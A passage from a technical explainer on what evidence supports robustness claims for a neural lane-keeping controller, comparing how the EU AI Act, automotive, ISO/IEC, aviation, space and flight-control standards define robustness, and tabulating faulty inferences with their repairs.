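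With E = 0.20, the disturbance bound limits the lasting deviation to 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 metres. This is well within the highway limit of 0.735 metres, but the limit on a narrower local road is 0.285 metres, so the same evidence is not enough there. A claim that the car never leaves its lane must also include the starting deviation. If the car starts 0.2 metres off centre, the bound is 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.54 metres, which is within the highway limit. If it starts 0.4 metres off centre, the bound rises to 0.78 metres and exceeds that limit.

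The combined evidence would support this claim: "In the model, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a straight highway, in the listed light and weather, stays within 0.54 metres of the lane's centre if it starts parallel to the lane and within 0.2 metres of the centre. This holds even if an attacker changes every colour value in every frame by up to 2/255."

The claim would still not cover bends, other speeds, side wind, late frames, or errors in the measured heading. It would also not cover the road patches that fooled OpenPilot, because they exceeded this pixel limit. It concerns only the car's position in the lane, so the car could satisfy it and still hit a stopped lorry.

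### Three ways to support the bound

One way to prove the bound is to model the camera with a formula or rendering program that gives the image for each position, heading and lighting condition. A verifier can then bound the detector's error over a range of positions. The proof depends on how well the rendered images match real ones, and current tools can handle only tiny ranges. Covering one metre of sideways movement would take about 100,000 of the camera shifts in the 2026 verification competition.

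A second way is to measure the error against an accurate reference on real roads. If 3,000 independent frames include no error above 0.15 metres, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one frame in a thousand has such an error. At 20 frames a second, that could still mean 72 bad frames an hour. A single bad frame hardly moves the car, but bad frames tend to occur together, such as on a wet road at night. Successive frames are therefore not independent samples, and counting whole drives is safer. If 300 independent drives include no large error, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of similar drives would include one. This evidence supports a claim about probability, but not one about attacks that were absent from the drives.

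A third way is to check the camera against a second system, which requires no proof about the network. Suppose satellite positioning and a detailed map locate the car to within 0.10 metres, and the software disengages lane keeping whenever this position differs from the camera's estimate by more than 0.25 metres. While lane keeping is engaged, the camera's estimate is wrong by at most 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres, so the lasting deviation is at most 0.525 metres. This bound also covers road patches, unless the attacker interferes with the second system too. The engineers have to prove the 0.10-metre bound and show that the car remains safe for the roughly 2.5 seconds an average driver takes to react after lane keeping disengages.

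### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The law and technical standards use "robustness" in several senses, so a claim of compliance needs the same scrutiny as a certificate. *Article 15* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attackers and names adversarial examples.

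Article 15 uses "robustness" mainly to mean tolerance of faults and ordinary variation, and treats resistance to an adversary as part of cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. It illustrates non-adversarial robustness with a hospital whose new X-ray machine changes how the images look.

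The article also uses "feedback loops" for systems that keep learning after release and whose biased outputs may influence their own later inputs. A steering loop with a fixed network is a feedback loop in the control-engineering sense, because its actions change what the camera records next, but it does not fit the article's description.

Article 15 does not specify a norm, a perturbation size or a stability margin, and it does not explicitly require closed-loop evidence. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but they have no duty to declare a certified radius.

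These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. The first delay came mainly because the supporting technical standards were late. Work on them continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

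Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the lane-keeping car. The Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex, and most of its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. That section includes the EU's approval rules for vehicles and civil aviation. The amendment moved machinery there too, and Cooley describes the effect for machinery. For Section B products, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the sector's own laws.

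### Automotive standards

Different road-vehicle standards cover hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a lane detector loses the lines in low sun. It excludes deliberate attacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI components. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI component. Robustness in this framework therefore mostly means tolerance of variation and faults, and the detector certificate alone would be minor evidence.

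ISO 21448 calls for evidence about the complete vehicle from simulation, track tests and road tests. This is closed-loop evidence, but it does not have to be a stability proof. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to keep the car inside its lane and aim for a stable lateral position. Here "stable" describes how the car drives, and the regulation includes track tests to check it. A Lyapunov certificate could support such a test by covering starting states that the test drivers did not try.

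### ISO/IEC 24029 on neural networks

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), is a published standard on formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026.

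In the ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness covers both natural and adversarial changes to a network's inputs, and "stability" is the extent to which the network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Even the policy u = 0 is perfectly stable by this definition, so a report that calls a policy "stable according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" may contain no information about the closed loop.

Part 2 is also stricter than much research practice because it requires a stability criterion to specify the sets of inputs and outputs and to hold over the whole input domain, not just on a set of examples. The lane detector's 900 certified images would not satisfy such a criterion for highway driving. ISO/IEC note that guarantees over all inputs are easier to specify when each input has a physical meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels.

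The series does include a closed-loop property, reachability, which concerns whether a system that acts on its environment can reach a given set of states. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025) describe it as a variation on stability or sensitivity for a system "used in a loop", where successive inputs form a coherent sequence. For the lane-keeping car, the question would be whether it can leave its lane. According to the draft, sampling can miss sequences that lead to the unwanted states. Developers can choose to assess reachability, but the series does not require it for every network.

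### Aviation and space guidance

In Issue 02 of its concept papers on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names generalisation, stability and robustness as aspects of a model's performance. Applicants must evaluate the component that contains the model across all pairs of operating parameters, such as rain and low sun for a camera. This does not guarantee coverage of every combination of three, such as rain, low sun and worn markings.

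EASA (2026) treats robustness testing as part of AI assurance, the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain. It asks whether that evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and lists cyber threats separately, among the things to monitor after deployment. So robustness here mainly means tolerating the conditions the aircraft may meet, although adversarial tests can contribute evidence.

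Issue 02 leaves verification of the component in the complete system to established aviation methods. A network that flies an aircraft would therefore still need evidence about the aircraft's behaviour, but the machine-learning guidance does not specify a stability proof. In November 2025, EASA published formal proposals for detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, it published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August 2026. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, which is often used to train closed-loop policies.

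European space guidance separates the two guarantees more clearly. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes Europe's space engineering standards, lists them as different kinds of verification. One is robustness to input variation, which requires that uncertain inputs not push the output across a decision boundary. The other is the robustness of a closed loop driven by a neural network, subject to disturbances and uncertainties. The handbook is not binding and excludes software in the most critical category.

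The handbook's advice on gradient masking is unsafe to follow without further tests. ECSS lists it as one way to mitigate vulnerability to adversarial examples, but it only hides these examples from some attacks.

### Stability margins in flight control

Conventional flight control has the most specific requirements. The US military specification MIL-F-9490D (1975) sets stability margins that depend on airspeed and frequency. In the normal speed range, and at frequencies below those where the airframe starts to flex, the feedback loop formed by the controller and the aircraft must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves, or if its phase shifts by 45 degrees. SAE's AS94900 contains similar requirements. Robustness here means a margin of the whole loop, so an engineer cannot show compliance by testing the controller alone.

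The one-number loop with k = 1.2 would narrowly fail, because it tolerates feedback only up to 1.83 times as strong as planned. With k = 1 it would pass, because it tolerates feedback between 0.2 and 2.2 times as strong as planned and has a phase margin of 53 degrees.

However, a pass would not establish a region of attraction. Engineers usually compute these margins from a linear model around one operating point, and that model leaves out the motor limit. For a neural policy, the margins would have to come with a certified region and a separate bound for false measurements.

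The table compares what each text means by robustness.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What robustness mainly means | Closed-loop evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tolerance of faults and variation; attacks come under cybersecurity | Not specified |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Tolerance of variation and faults; ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks | Vehicle-level evidence, but no stability proof |
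| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 2 published, Part 3 in draft | Tolerance of natural and adversarial input changes | Optional, as reachability |
| EASA guidance | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | Performance under normal and abnormal conditions | Left to established system assurance |
| ECSS handbook | Published as guidance | Input tolerance and closed-loop robustness, as separate items | Described, not required |
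| MIL-F-9490D and AS94900 | Long-established specifications | Closed-loop gain and phase margins | Required |

### Faulty inferences and how to repair them

The evidence for each inference below may be sound. The last column lists either additional evidence that would justify the conclusion or a version of the conclusion that the existing evidence supports.

| Faulty inference | Why it fails | Evidence that would repair it |
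|---|---|---|
| The detector has a certified radius, so its estimate is correct. | The certificate compares estimates with each other. | A bound on the error against the true position |
| The verifier certified 90 per cent of test images, so 90 per cent of a drive is safe. | Each certificate covers one image, and failures may occur in runs. | A bound over all operating conditions, or a statistical bound on whole drives |
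| PGD found no adversarial example, so none exists. | The search can miss examples, especially if gradients are masked. | A verifier's proof; otherwise a claim limited to the attacks tried |
| The policy hardly reacts to small input changes, so the loop is stable. | The plant may be unstable, or a delay may destabilise it. | A Lyapunov proof for the closed loop, including the delay |
| The loop is asymptotically stable, so a false sensor reading does little harm. | Stable loops can amplify errors many times over. | A disturbance gain, and a bound on the sensor error |
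| All simulated runs converged, so the whole region is safe. | The runs cover only the sampled starting states and a limited time. | A verified level set that trajectories cannot leave |
| Random sensor noise barely moved the car, so an attacker cannot do much more. | An attacker can time the errors to match the loop's oscillation. | A worst-case bound on the deviation |
| The attacker can change pixels only slightly, so the position error is small. | The network may turn small pixel changes into large position errors. | A bound on the position error in metres |
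| The loop has good gain and phase margins, so it recovers from any push. | The margins describe behaviour near one operating point. | A certified region of attraction that includes the push |
| The classifier's internal state converges, so its label resists attack. | An attack may move the starting state into another class's region. | A bound from image change to starting state, and a certified region for each class |
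| The network meets a robustness standard, so it resists attackers. | The standard may cover only faults and ordinary variation. | The exact requirement it met, with an explicit threat model and results for it |
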